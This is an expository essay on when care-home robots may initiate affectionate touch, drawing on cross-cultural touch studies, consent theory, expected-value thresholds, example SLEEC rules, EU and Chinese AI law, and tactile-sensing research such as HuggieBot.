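Studies with children mostly describe children touching robots, such as Huggable, a robotic teddy bear for hospitals. Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan (2007) put QRIO, a small humanoid that giggled when someone touched its head, in a Californian nursery for several months. The toddlers gradually came to treat it more like another child than a toy. These results show that children can enjoy contact with robots, but not how an upset child reacts when a robot reaches for him first.

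A child's yes may also be less reliable than an adult's. In an experiment by Vollmer and colleagues (2018), children aged seven to nine often gave the same wrong answers as a group of robots in a simple visual task, while adults resisted. A child who copies a robot's obvious mistake may well accept a hug because the robot seems to expect one. Adults can make this worse by telling children to be nice to the robot. A parent or nurse should tell the child, before the robot offers a hug, that he can say no and that the robot won't mind.

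## Cultural and individual differences in welcome touch

When a resident's words and movements don't show whether she wants a hand on her arm, a robot could guess from what people of her country of birth, sex, age or religion usually want, but these averages may tell it very little about her. Her care record probably lists these traits, and designers could write a rule for each. Such rules have some basis, since observers have found that pairs of Greeks and Italians touch each other more than English, French or Dutch pairs do.

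### Maps of who may touch where

A *touch-area map* is an outline of the body on which someone colours the places where a particular person may touch them. Suvilehto, Nummenmaa and colleagues (2019) collected such maps online from 386 British and 255 Japanese people for *Cross-cultural similarity in relationship-specific social touching*. Each participant chose one person for every kind of relationship they had, such as an aunt or a female friend, and also considered a male and a female stranger. For each person, they rated their emotional bond and how pleasant that person's touch would be, from 1 to 10, then coloured a front and a back view of the body.

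The maps looked very similar in the two countries. Partners could touch almost anywhere, close relatives and friends could touch the head and upper body, and strangers could touch only the hands.

The researchers then tested what predicted the touchable area, the share of the outline that a participant had coloured. Pleasantness explained 11.3% of the variation between maps, emotional bond explained 8.6%, and being British or Japanese explained 0.4%. Together, they explained about 20%, so most of the variation had other causes.

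The 0.4% figure probably understates culture's influence somewhat. The maps covered everyone from spouses to strangers, which makes the total variation large and culture's share of it small. Japanese participants also expected less pleasure than British participants from almost everyone's touch, so some of culture's influence may have been attributed to pleasantness.

The whole-body figure also doesn't show a difference in how willing people are to have their hands touched, and the hands are where a robot is most likely to touch them. British participants were more willing to let people they weren't close to touch their hands. The estimates imply that, at the weakest bond, they allowed touch on about 12 percentage points more of the hands' area, and that this gap closes at a bond of about 7 out of 10. A new robot has no bond with anyone, so it starts at the point where the two countries differ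 most.

Pleasantness was the best predictor but is the least useful to a robot, which can't know how pleasant Ruth would find its touch unless it asks her or someone who knows her.

### How often people touch in 45 countries

Country mattered more in *Affective Interpersonal Touch in Close Relationships*, a survey of 14,478 people in 45 countries by Sorokowska, Saluja and colleagues. They asked whether people had embraced, stroked, kissed or hugged their partner, their youngest child, a male friend or a female friend in the past week. On average across countries, 93% had touched their partner in at least one of these ways, but only 57% had in China. For male friends, the average was 63%, and the lowest figure was 29%, in Poland.

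Country explained 24.4% of the variation in how many of the four kinds of touch people used with a partner, about 14% with friends and 7% with their own child. A hypothetical case illustrates what such shares would mean for a robot that pats everyone in one group and nobody in another. The groups are the same size, but more members of the first would welcome a pat.

| Share of variation explained by group | Where a share of this size was found | Members who would welcome a pat | How often the robot is wrong |
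| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24.4% | Touch with a partner | 75% and 25% | 25% |
| 14% | Touch with friends | 69% and 31% | 31% |
| 7% | Touch with one's own child | 63% and 37% | 37% |
| 0.4% | Touchable area in Britain and Japan | 53% and 47% | 47% |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time. A robot is not a resident's spouse, so at best it could probably be as accurate as a friend, and it would still misjudge nearly a third of residents.

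Country averages can also mislead. Sorokowska, Kowal and colleagues (2023), in *Love and affectionate touch toward romantic partners all over the world*, used data from the same survey to score how many of the four kinds of touch people used with their partners. The Dutch averaged 58 out of 100, close to the Chinese at 53, while the neighbouring Belgians averaged 92. This may be a sampling quirk, since there were only 60 Dutch participants, but a robot that relied on these averages would treat Dutch and Belgian residents very differently. People also varied widely within Pakistan, where the average was 61 with a standard deviation of 37.

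The survey only partly supported the division researchers have often made between high-contact and low-contact cultures. Swedes, for example, scored 94 with their partners, although Northern Europeans supposedly avoid touch.

### How a stroke feels in Johannesburg and Liverpool

Both surveys asked people to remember or imagine touch. In *Is cultural context the crucial touch?* (Hewitt, Besharati and colleagues, 2025), an experimenter hidden behind a screen instead used a make-up brush to stroke the forearms and palms of 21 women in Johannesburg and 15 in Liverpool. The brush moved at either 3 centimetres a second, which suits C-tactile fibres, or 18 centimetres a second.

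On scales from 0 to 100, the women in South Africa rated the touch as more positive than the women in Liverpool did (77 against 62) and much less intense (24 against 56). Pleasantness ratings differed most for slow strokes on the forearm, which is how a robot would probably try to comfort someone. These averaged 89 in Johannesburg and 69 in Liverpool, compared with 80 and 75 for slow strokes on the palm. Recorded brain activity also differed more between palm and arm in the South African group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that touch on the palm may mean more socially in South Africa, but they did not test this.

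The experiment was small, and a different experimenter did the stroking in each country, so the women may have been responding partly to the experimenter. Individuals also varied a great deal. One woman in Johannesburg rated the slow stroke on her forearm 14 for pleasantness, lower than anyone in Liverpool did.

The women in Johannesburg had less positive attitudes to touch from unfamiliar people than those in Liverpool, averaging 2.8 out of 5 compared with 3.4. Hewitt and colleagues think that high rates of violence in South Africa may be one reason, and that the laboratory, by contrast, felt safe. A robot that approached one of these women in a corridor could therefore be much less welcome than the brush was.

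These findings are consistent because how often people touch, where they allow it and how it feels are different things. Japanese participants allowed people other than their partners to touch slightly more of their bodies than British participants did (17% against 15%), yet expected to enjoy it less. Sorokowska and colleagues also found that country mattered more, partly because they compared partners with partners and friends with friends, and because 45 countries differ more than two. A robot with a single setting for how much a culture likes touch would get some of these differences wrong at any setting.

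### Gender and the robot's voice

The toucher's sex mattered more than country in the touch-area maps. Excluding partners, participants let women touch 18% of their bodies on average and men 12%. Japanese women distinguished most between men and women, while Japanese men showed no significant preference. However, the toucher's sex explained only about 2% of the variation.

A robot's voice, name or body may suggest that it is male or female. In the online experiment in which a robot patted a worker on the back, women who watched it pat a woman rated it as less capable than when it didn't touch her. Howcroft and colleagues report that the robot's male voice may have been the reason, but this is a guess because the researchers did not test a female voice.

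Sexual orientation may matter too. In *Heterosexual, gay, and lesbian people's reactivity to virtual caresses*, Fusaro, Lisi and colleagues (2021) had people wear headsets and watch a male or female figure caress a virtual body that seemed to be their own. Heterosexual men found caresses from the female figure more appropriate, while heterosexual women found both equally appropriate overall. Gay men also made no distinction, and lesbian women preferred the female figure only for intimate parts of the body. Nobody felt a touch, but the differences are a reason not to assign robot voices by a resident's sex. It would be better to let residents choose the voice, though choosing one doesn't mean they consent to the robot's touch.

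### Religious rules against touch

Many Orthodox Jews and many observant Muslims avoid touching people of the opposite sex outside their marriage and close family. They commonly make exceptions for medical care, which would cover a nurse taking a pulse but are unlikely to cover a robot stroking an arm. People differ in how strictly they follow these rules.

How these rules apply to machines is unclear. If a rule is about contact between men and women, a robot may fall outside it, as a massage chair does. If the rule is also about modesty, a woman may object to a robot with a man's voice and build. If a man is controlling the robot's arm from another room, she could reasonably consider the touch his. The care home should ask her, and tell her about any remote operator when it does, since that could change her answer.

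Knowing which rules about touch a person keeps is much more useful than knowing how religious she is. In the 45-country survey, people in more religious countries used fewer kinds of touch with their partners, but a country's religiosity did not significantly predict touch with friends or children. The women in Johannesburg described themselves as much more religious than those in Liverpool, and they liked the stroking more. A robot can infer little about whether a woman would welcome touch from a care record that lists only "Muslim" or "Jewish". If the record includes "does not shake hands with men" and she regards the robot as male, it should not initiate affectionate touch.

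### Age and generation

Younger people in the survey used more kinds of affectionate touch in every relationship. Because participants all answered at about the same time, the results can't show whether people touch less as they age or whether earlier generations always touched less. The survey therefore doesn't justify designing robots to touch older people less.

The survey also recorded what people did, which may differ from what they wanted. An 84-year-old widow may hug few people because most of those she used to hug have died. Danish care staff described some residents as hungry for touch, and such people would score low in a survey like this one.

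### Reactions to robots in different countries

Researchers have rarely compared how people in different countries respond to a robot's touch. Howcroft and colleagues reviewed studies of robots that talk and touch, but found too little information about participants' backgrounds to analyse culture.

The closest comparison used only written descriptions. Ren and Belpaeme (2025), in *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction*, had language models describe touches to a bare arm that would express an emotion to a Chinese person, a Belgian or someone of no particular culture. Ninety people then judged what each touch expressed and whether it was appropriate. When a robot touched a human, they gave these answers:

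| Readers | Culture the touch was written for | Judged inappropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | Chinese | 29% |
| Belgian | Belgian | 29% |
| Belgian | Chinese | 40% |
| Chinese | Belgian | 35% |
| No specified background | None | 27% |

Readers judged touches written for the wrong culture less favorably than those written for the right one, which is some support for adapting robots to culture. But they judged touches written for no particular culture about as favorably as those written for the right one, so designers might avoid most of the problem by not tailoring touch to culture. Each group had only 18 readers, so two or three unusually strict ones could account for much of the difference.

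The readers' interpretations matter more for Ruth. Even with the right culture, only 41% of the Chinese and 37% of the Belgians recognised touches meant to express sympathy. With the wrong culture, the figures were 11% and 17%, compared with about 8% for guessing. Readers often judged touches inappropriate when they took them for love, and one touch they took for love was a gentle run of the fingertips from elbow to hand. A robot that stroked Ruth's forearm to show sympathy might therefore seem to be making an advance.

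Stereotypes about which countries like robots have also been poor predictors of how people react to them. Hoffmann and Krämer mention the idea that Japanese people sense a spiritual presence in machines, which might suggest they would welcome a robot's touch. But when more than 50 volunteers in Japan and Australia met Geminoid-F, an android that looks like a young Japanese woman, the Australians seemed more comfortable, according to SBS's *Australians comfortable with robots*. The volunteers talked to the android and initiated the touch themselves, by touching its hand. *Designing for culturally responsive social robots* describes a six-country survey in which Japanese participants were significantly more worried about robots' effect on society.

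### Stranger, nurse, pet or object

Touch-area maps show that permission depends on who is touching, so a robot's designers need to know what people take it for.

If the robot counts as a stranger, it should touch only the person's hands, in both Britain and Japan. But Humanitude carers avoid touching the hands first, so the robot should hold out its own hand and let the person take it.

Nurses may touch far more of the body than strangers, but mainly because their work requires it. A robot that washes Ruth has a similar reason to touch her arm, but only until it finishes washing her. Treating the robot as a pet would give it even less permission to reach out, because people do most of the touching with pets and can push them away.

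People seem to treat robots partly as objects when touching them. In *Mapping Embodied Affective Touch Strategies on a Humanoid Robot* (2026), participants touched the robot's torso more often than maps of touch between people would predict. But people don't seem to give robots the same freedom to touch them. In Ren and Belpaeme's study, readers whose culture matched the description judged 12% of human touches to a robot inappropriate, compared with 29% of a robot's touches to a human.

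It is therefore safest to treat a robot as a stranger when it reaches for someone, even if that person handles it as an object. Researchers could check this by asking people to colour in body maps to show where a robot may touch them. *PrioriTouch* (2025) describes a similar study in which people rated their comfort with robot contact on 37 parts of the body, separately for practical help, emergencies and sympathy. A care home could ask its residents the same thing about two or three places, such as the hand and shoulder.

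### Whether to start from cultural defaults

The best argument for cultural defaults is that every robot has to start with some assumptions about touch. An outstretched hand may seem neutral to a British designer, but handshakes are less common in Japan. If designers ignore culture, their robots will follow the customs of whoever they were tested on, mostly students. A robot that starts with no information may also leave a new resident without comfort for weeks or make an offer she finds rude. Some designers already account for culture. *S.E.A.G.R* (2026), for instance, presents a framework for a greeting robot that adapts to both culture and emotion.

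A default would be useful if it were right most of the time and easy to correct. But the figures for friends suggest it would be wrong about nearly a third of people, even if the robot identified their culture correctly. If the robot guessed their culture from a face, a name or an accent, it would make more mistakes, and many people would resent the guess even when it was right.

> Keiko is 86. She grew up in Osaka, moved to Liverpool at 24 and worked there as a hairdresser for thirty years. She greets her friends with a hug. She now has dementia and has begun to speak Japanese again.

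A robot with Japanese defaults might keep its distance from a woman who has spent most of her life touching people. British defaults might suit her better, unless dementia has brought back the manners of her childhood, and the surveys can't show whether it has. Suvilehto and colleagues excluded Japanese participants who had spent more than a year abroad and British participants whose first language wasn't English. These exclusions made the comparison between countries cleaner but removed the people for whom a cultural default is most likely to fail.

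A default based on cultural background would be discriminatory even if it only ever made the robot more cautious and the robot never touched anyone against their will. Keiko would at worst miss a pat, which is a small loss for one resident on one evening. Across a whole home, though, the robot would offer comfort to residents with British backgrounds and stay away from those with Asian backgrounds, even though none of them had asked it to.

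A robot that starts cautiously with everyone doesn't have to guess from a person's ancestry whether she welcomes touch. It can speak, hold out a hand if she seems interested, and do no more until it knows something about her in particular. Residents who want more can take the hand, and those who don't can ignore it. The robot should not offer even a hand to someone who keeps a religious rule against such contact, because that rule is her own commitment and not a guess about her.

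Cultural knowledge is more useful to the staff than to the robot, because it helps them decide what to ask. A nurse who knows that handshakes or a male voice may be a problem can ask every new resident about both when they move in. If Keiko's answer predicts her later wishes nine times out of ten, asking her once leads to about a third as many mistakes as guessing from her country.

Some residents can't answer and have no relatives to answer for them. If Keiko were in that position, her country of birth would be one of the few things the staff knew about her. The robot still couldn't infer from it whether to hold her hand, but the staff would have a good reason to look for a carer who speaks Japanese.

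## Writing the rule a robot should follow

Holding out a hand to Keiko and waiting is one possible touch policy. Designers could instead forbid the robot to start any affectionate touch, let it do so with a resident's standing permission, or let it do so whenever the touch will probably do more good than harm. Each policy suits only some residents.

### Never starting a touch

The simplest policy is that the robot never reaches for anyone, but residents may touch it. In *Distributed agency in HRI*, researchers followed this policy when they steered a plant-watering robot through the common rooms of a home for people with severe dementia. The robot looked like a small ship, and one resident patted its soft toy captain as he walked past. Residents grabbed the robot aggressively three times, and some tried to tip it over. The researchers adopted the policy to protect residents and didn't compare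 it with any other, so the study doesn't show that it works best.

Forbidding a robot to initiate affectionate touch prevents it from acting on a misreading of someone's face or silence. Staff can explain the policy to a family in one sentence, and an inspector can check it by watching the robot. Residents may also lose little, since the benefits found in the PARO trials came from touch that residents controlled.

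However, it fails people who want contact and can't start it. One woman in the study stretched out her hand towards the robot as if she were coaxing a cat, but it drove past her. A man with ALS may not be able to stretch out a hand.

### Offering and waiting

Ruth is a good candidate for an offer of touch. She can move her arms but may not find the words, and nobody knows whether she wants to be touched this evening. If the robot holds out a hand, she can take it without speaking or easily ignore it.

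The rule must also cover a person who does nothing. The ethics committee for the plant-watering study advised the researchers to treat a positive or neutral response as consent and a negative one as withdrawal. That is reasonable for a robot that drives past a table, but a robot that holds out its hand and treats a neutral response as consent would touch everyone who didn't object in time. It should instead keep its hand out long enough for someone slow to respond to take it, perhaps half a minute, and lower it if they don't.

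If a robot holds out its hand and waits for the resident to take it, a resident who can't lift her arm gets no touch even if she wants it, and one who has always been polite and takes any hand held out to her gets touch she doesn't want.

### Starting with standing permission

Standing permission works best for someone like the man with ALS who wants a hand on his shoulder when he is in pain. He can't reach for the robot, but he can stop it with a long blink.

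The same policy fails Joan, who wrote that she wanted hugs, even from robots, but now stiffens when anyone puts an arm around her. A robot that followed her letter might let go as soon as she stiffened, but it would already have frightened her. It would do the same the next evening unless somebody had recorded her reaction.

### Starting when the expected benefit is high

A more ambitious policy would have the robot estimate how likely a resident is to welcome its touch, and initiate touch if the probability is high enough. This policy is most defensible for someone like a woman with advanced dementia who can't reach or speak and never wrote down what she wanted, but whose face relaxes whenever a carer strokes her hand. Under the other policies the robot would never touch her, although she might well enjoy it.

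A short calculation shows how high the probability has to be. Let *p* be the probability that she would welcome the touch, *B* the benefit if she does, and *H* the harm if she doesn't, measured in the same units. The expected value of touching her is then:

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*

If leaving her alone counts as zero, the robot should touch her only if this is positive, which means:

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

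The threshold is 0.5 if the harm *H* and the benefit *B* are equally large, 0.9 if *H* is nine times *B*, and 0.99 if *H* is 99 times *B*.

Nobody has measured *H* or *B* for a robot's caress, so the ratio is a matter of judgement, but there are good reasons to set it high. A welcome caress may comfort someone for a few minutes, while an unwelcome one may frighten her for the evening and keep her out of the lounge for a week. The harm could be far greater for someone with a history of abuse, and the robot usually won't know who has one.

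The threshold also applies only when the alternative is to do nothing. If the robot could do something else of value *A*, such as fetching a carer, touch has to be better than that, and the threshold rises to (*H* + *A*) / (*H* + *B*). With *B* at 1, *H* at 9 and *A* at 0.5, the threshold is 0.95. A robot in a well-staffed home should therefore initiate touch less often than one in a home where no carer is free.

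### Ruth's case in numbers

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that residents would welcome 60% of the robot's approaches. Suppose also that 90% of those who would welcome a touch give the robot a friendly look first, and so do 20% of those who wouldn't. When the robot holds out its hand, 70% of the welcoming residents take it, and 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 approaches, this gives:

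| What the robot has seen | Would welcome touch | Would not | Probability of welcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 600 | 400 | 0.60 |
| A friendly look | 540 | 80 | 0.87 |
| A friendly look, then she takes the hand | 378 | 4 | 0.99 |

After a friendly look from Ruth, the probability that she would welcome touch is 0.87, which is below the threshold of 0.9, so the robot shouldn't touch her. But it can hold out its hand, since an unwelcome offer does much less harm than an unwelcome touch. If an unwelcome offer did half as much harm as a welcome offer did good, the threshold for offering would be one third. If Ruth takes the hand, the probability rises to 0.99 and the robot can let her hold it. It still shouldn't stroke her arm, because taking its hand is mainly evidence that she wants to hold hands.

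Of the remaining 380 residents, who don't give a friendly look, only 60 (about 16%) would welcome a touch. The robot should not touch anyone in this group and should leave the comforting to a carer.

The figure of 0.99 holds only if, among people who don't want to be touched, those who look friendly are no more likely than the rest to take the hand. This is doubtful, because politeness makes people do both. If 30% of the 80 friendly-looking but unwilling residents took the hand, the probability would be 0.94. If 60% did, it would be 0.89, and the robot shouldn't go ahead. At Georgia Tech, all 11 students who had said they would have preferred no touch let the robot touch them again, so the assumed 5% may be far too low.

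The starting figure of 60% should also come from people in Ruth's state, not from cheerful residents in the morning. If only 30% of crying residents would welcome a touch, a friendly look would raise the probability to just 0.66, but taking the robot's offered hand would still raise it to 0.96. A wrong starting figure therefore affects a robot that relies on offers less than one that relies on faces.

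### Why a probability is not permission

Suppose a robot touches 100 residents and is right about 95 of them. With *H* at nine times *B*, the benefits are worth 95 and the harms 45, so the policy comes out well ahead. It has also touched five people against their wishes. Those who see consent as a constraint think that the benefits to the other 95 can't justify this. They would argue roughly as follows:

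1. Ruth's body is her own, so it is up to her whether anyone touches it for her comfort.
2. She gives permission by doing something, such as saying yes or taking a hand. The fact that she would enjoy a touch is not permission.
3. What other residents gain does nothing to compensate her, because they are different people.
4. So even a very high probability that she would enjoy the touch doesn't entitle the robot to start it.

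Robert Nozick called limits of this kind side constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). They rule out certain ways of treating people, however good the total result would be. Medicine already works like this in ordinary cases. If a patient is awake and able to answer, a surgeon has to ask her before operating, even if the surgeon is 95% sure she would agree.

A robot can never be certain that it has permission either, so the constraint can't require certainty. If it did, the robot couldn't even hold Maria's hand when she asked it to, because it might have misheard her. Defenders of the constraint can let the robot act when someone has probably given permission, but not when she would only probably like the touch. Ruth's friendly look is only evidence that she would like it, whereas her taking the robot's hand is evidence of permission. How sure the robot has to be that she meant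 to take it still depends on weighing harm and benefit.

The two views therefore lead to much the same rule for Ruth, but to different rules for the woman with advanced dementia, who can't give permission at all. If carers' reports made *p* high enough, someone who weighs benefits and harms would let the robot stroke her hand. A defender of the constraint could reply that when a person can't decide for herself, somebody who knows her should decide for her and watch how she responds, and that a robot's estimate is no substitute. This reply is convincing for affectionate touch because little is lost if the robot doesn't touch her, since a carer can stroke her hand or lay it on something soft.

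The most defensible policy is for the robot to use probabilities only to decide whether to offer touch. It should initiate touch only with someone who gave standing permission while she had the capacity to consent, can't easily reach for the robot, and can stop the touch. If her record rules out touch, the robot shouldn't even offer.

### Turning the policy into SLEEC rules

The policy needs to be in a form that a robot can run and that nurses and relatives can read. SLEEC rules, which express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, meet both needs. Each rule has a default and a list of exceptions. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, explain that designers first list *events*, which happen at an instant, and *measures*, which are facts the robot can look up. In a touch policy,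 Ruth taking the robot's hand might be an event, and whether her record allows touch might be a measure.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives an example for a healthcare robot. The robot normally opens the curtains when the user tells it to. If she is undressed, it leaves them closed and tells her why, but if she is also highly distressed, it opens them.

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) give priority to the last exception when several are true at once. They wrote nine rules for a humanoid that coaches patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. Under one rule, the robot encourages a patient who has done too few repetitions. If exercise has also caused the patient a physical problem, a later exception applies, and the robot suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

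The order of the exceptions in a rule about touch is an ethical decision. A designer who copied the curtain example might end the rule with "unless she is highly distressed, in which case stroke her arm". The robot might then touch a distressed resident again just after she had pushed it away, because her distress would override her refusal. The exception for refusal has to come last so that it overrides the others.

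A policy for an evening in Ruth's lounge could look like this, in a simplified version of De Sanctis and colleagues' notation:

```
RULE Call
IF she is crying
THEN reach a carer WITHIN 3 minutes
     OTHERWISE ring the nurse in charge

SCOPE Affectionate touch
RULE Comfort
IF she is crying
THEN speak to her AND hold out a hand for 30 seconds
UNLESS she may be in pain
     IN WHICH CASE speak to her AND keep both hands down
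UNLESS her standing permission covers this AND she can stop the robot
     IN WHICH CASE name the touch AND touch only the place in her record
UNLESS her record rules out touch OR she takes the robot for a person
     IN WHICH CASE speak to her AND keep both hands down
UNLESS she has shown dissent this evening
     IN WHICH CASE move away

SCOPE Affectionate touch
RULE Hold
IF she and the robot are touching
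THEN keep the touch light and still
UNLESS 10 minutes have passed OR she has fallen asleep
     IN WHICH CASE end the touch slowly
UNLESS she shows dissent
     IN WHICH CASE end the touch at once AND move away
```

The exception for pain comes before the one for standing permission so that the man with ALS still gets the hand on his shoulder he asked for. If the order were reversed, his pain would cancel the permission he gave for that situation. The scope line limits the effect of dissent to affectionate touch, so the robot will still catch a resident who trips, even if she has refused a caress.

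The call to a carer is a separate rule without exceptions, so that nothing about touch can block it. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe an exception that could have blocked a call for help. ALMI, a home-care robot, had a rule to call the emergency services if it found someone on the floor, unless the person did not assent. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot would not have called. Calinescu and colleagues therefore limited the exception to people who were responsive.

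If a resident doesn't respond, the robot should call for help but should not caress her. It therefore needs to measure assent and dissent separately, because "not assenting" covers both a resident who has refused and one who hasn't responded.

These rules work only as well as the robot can tell when their conditions are met. A robot that can't reliably detect dissent can't follow the last exception in either of the two touch rules, and its makers should stop it from initiating touch. Calinescu and colleagues go further and count cancelling a project as a good outcome if developers can't make the robot follow its rules. They also quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. When none of the rules fits, the robot should avoid touching the person and call someone.

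Some protections should not depend on the rules. De Sanctis and colleagues leave severe physical problems to the robot's basic control system. That system should also handle letting go, so that the robot's fingers open when someone pulls, even if the software that evaluates the rules has crashed.

### The preference record

Both the offer and the standing permission depend on a preference record, which tells the robot what a particular resident has said about touch. Haklidir's six items for storing a permission are a useful start, but the record also needs to show how the person stops the robot, when someone last checked with her, and what she has refused. Maria's might look like this:

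| Item | Maria's entry |
| --- | --- |
| Who decided, and when | Maria, with her night nurse, on 3 November |
| What the robot may do | Offer a hand for her to hold |
| Where | Hands only |
| What she has ruled out | Stroking, hugs, and anyone operating the robot remotely |
| When | At night, if she is awake |
| Time limit | Ten minutes, or until she falls asleep |
| Whether it may start the touch | No |
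| How she stops it | She lifts her hand or says "enough" |
| Next review | 3 December, or sooner if her health changes |
| Refusals | 19 November: ignored the hand, no reason recorded |

For a resident who can't make decisions about touch, the record should show who supplied each entry and how they know. "Her daughter says she likes a hand on her shoulder" is useful but weaker evidence than "she leaned into the nurse's hand on four evenings this week". Neither entry counts as standing permission from the resident.

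It should be easier to restrict the robot than to give it more freedom. If Maria pulls away, the robot should record this and stop offering touch for the night. Only a person who has talked to her should be able to allow a new kind of touch. Otherwise the robot might conclude that she would like a hug because she had accepted its hand twenty times.

Entries also go out of date at different speeds. Calinescu and colleagues point out that people may need to renew consent only every few days or weeks, while a robot makes decisions in fractions of a second. The robot can look up Maria's standing preferences in the record, but it has to check whether she is willing each time it offers touch, and watch for dissent throughout.

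A record of someone's fears and refusals is sensitive. In *Ethical Robot Design Considerations for Individuals Suffering from a Neurodegenerative Disease*, Sylvester, Temesgen and colleagues suggest methods that keep data on a person's own device. The robot in the lounge needs a record that Ruth doesn't want touch, but the company that built it doesn't have to know her reasons.

### What the law requires

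The European Union's AI Act has no rule specifically about robots that caress people, but two parts of it affect them. One bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban covers only systems that also substantially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

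The non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of a robot that forces older people into activities against their free choice and seriously harms their mental health. A robot that held residents' hands to pressure them into something seriously harmful could break the same ban. An ordinary unwelcome pat probably wouldn't, because it doesn't change what the person decides to do. The guidelines also generally treat bruises and temporary discomfort as minor harms, but add that the same harm may be significant for a vulnerable person. Most unwelcome touch is therefore left to other law, such as the law of battery.

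The Act also regulates emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data such as facial expressions and gestures. Under the guidelines, observing that a person is smiling is not emotion recognition, but concluding that they are happy is. Pain and tiredness don't count as emotions. A robot that used Ruth's friendly look to work out whether she wanted to be touched would probably fall under these rules, because it would be inferring her intentions, but it probably wouldn't if it only felt the weight of her hand on its palm.

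In the EU, emotion recognition is illegal in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A school therefore couldn't use a robot that hugs pupils when it infers that they are sad. The European Commission places care robots outside this ban, even though care homes are workplaces. A home must still take precautions against the robot analysing its staff's emotions.

Where emotion recognition is not banned, it counts as high-risk. The stricter duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duty to tell people that a system is recognising their emotions was not postponed and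 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review. A care home can tell Ruth this, but she may not understand or may forget by the evening, so the notice protects her much less than it protects Maria.

The Omnibus also changed how the Act applies to machinery, which may include many care robots. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write the Act's high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

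China has addressed emotional attachment more directly. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft would require providers to help older users name an emergency contact, and would forbid services that simulate an older user's relatives. If the ban remains in the final text, it could affect UBTECH's plan to give older adults who live alone free robots that copy a particular person's face and voice. The draft mainly concerns conversation and sets no conditions for touch.

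Most guidance for care robots is too general to settle when a robot may touch someone. *Designing user-centered policy for social robotics* (Dosso, Martin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 47 policies published between 2010 and April 2021. It found that 60% recommended respect for human rights and dignity, and 47% called for an ethical code of conduct. The main themes included discrimination, deception and liability, but not touch. Dosso and colleagues also interviewed 17 people with professional or personal experience of ageing and dementia, who wanted policies to cover dementia more fully. The policies predate the AI Act and the current talking humanoids, so newer guidance may be more specific.

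Calinescu and colleagues describe a UK approach that applies existing health, consumer and data protection law to care robots, with guidance from bodies such as the Care Quality Commission. A care home there would still need its own written policy on affectionate touch, because these laws don't determine whether the robot should hold out its hand to Ruth.

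## Training a robot to judge when touch is welcome

Under the rules for Ruth's lounge, the robot moves away if she shows dissent, so engineers have to teach it to recognize dissent. They usually train software for this on examples, because nobody can list every way a person might show it. A comforting robot has to learn whether a person is willing to be touched, which contact suits her, and when to start and stop. Researchers have collected useful data on the kind of contact and its timing, but very little on willingness, because hardly anyone has recorded people with dementia accepting or refusing a robot's touch.

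### Sensing a hand on the robot

Pressure sensors under a robot's soft covering can register where a hand presses and how hard. The motors can measure the torque on each joint, which rises when someone pushes the arm. A camera can track a person's head and shoulders, which may show whether she is leaning in or turning away. A classifier, a program trained on examples that people have labelled, then sorts these signals into categories such as a pat or a push.

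Crowder, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human–Robot Interaction*, worked out how many sensors a robot needs to recognise social touch. Twelve people in virtual-reality headsets touched a simulated humanoid in everyday situations, such as thanking it for a cake or stopping it from driving over a puzzle. The researchers picked out eight common gestures, which 18 people then performed in 5,520 trials. A classifier's accuracy in identifying the gestures levelled off at about 18 sensors per 24 centimetres of the robot's arm, or one every 1.3 centimetres.

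However, the simulation recorded only where a hand touched the robot, not how hard or how fast. Ruth's hand might cover the same sensors whether she was resting it on the robot's arm or pushing the arm away. To detect a refusal, a robot probably needs to measure force more than it needs more contact sensors.

In *Mapping Embodied Affective Touch Strategies on a Humanoid Robot*, people used touch to express eight feelings or intentions, including comfort, anger and a wish for attention. The touches for different feelings or intentions differed mainly in hand movement on the robot's arm and in pressure on its torso. A classifier trained on touches to one part of the body may therefore fail on another.

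Like most recent work on tactile sensing, both studies recorded people touching robots. Their methods transfer well to an offer of touch, where the robot has to detect whether Ruth has taken its hand and whether she is now pulling away. They transfer poorly to stroking, because neither study shows what a robot would sense if someone stiffened under its hand. The people who stopped the simulated robot were correcting its mistakes rather than protecting themselves from its touch.

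### How HuggieBot 3.0 chooses a gesture

*In the Arms of a Robot* (Block, Seifi and colleagues, 2022) describes the most developed attempt to teach a robot to touch people in ways they like. The robot, HuggieBot 3.0, can rub, pat or squeeze someone during a hug. To train it, the researchers had 32 volunteers each give 16 hugs to its predecessor, HuggieBot 2.0. During each hug, the volunteer held still or rubbed, patted or squeezed the robot. An experimenter chose how the robot responded, and the volunteer rated that response on a scale where 5 was neutral.

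A microphone and a pressure sensor in the robot's inflated back pick up what the person is doing. The software calculates 80 statistics, such as the average pressure, from about a second of signal at a time. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then classifies the gesture. It was right 88% of the time on recordings the researchers had kept out of training.

The robot picks its response at random, but favours those that people rated highly. If *r* is the average rating of a response to the gesture it has just detected, the probability of choosing that response is:

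*p* = (*r* − 5)³ / the sum of (*r* − 5)³ over all possible responses

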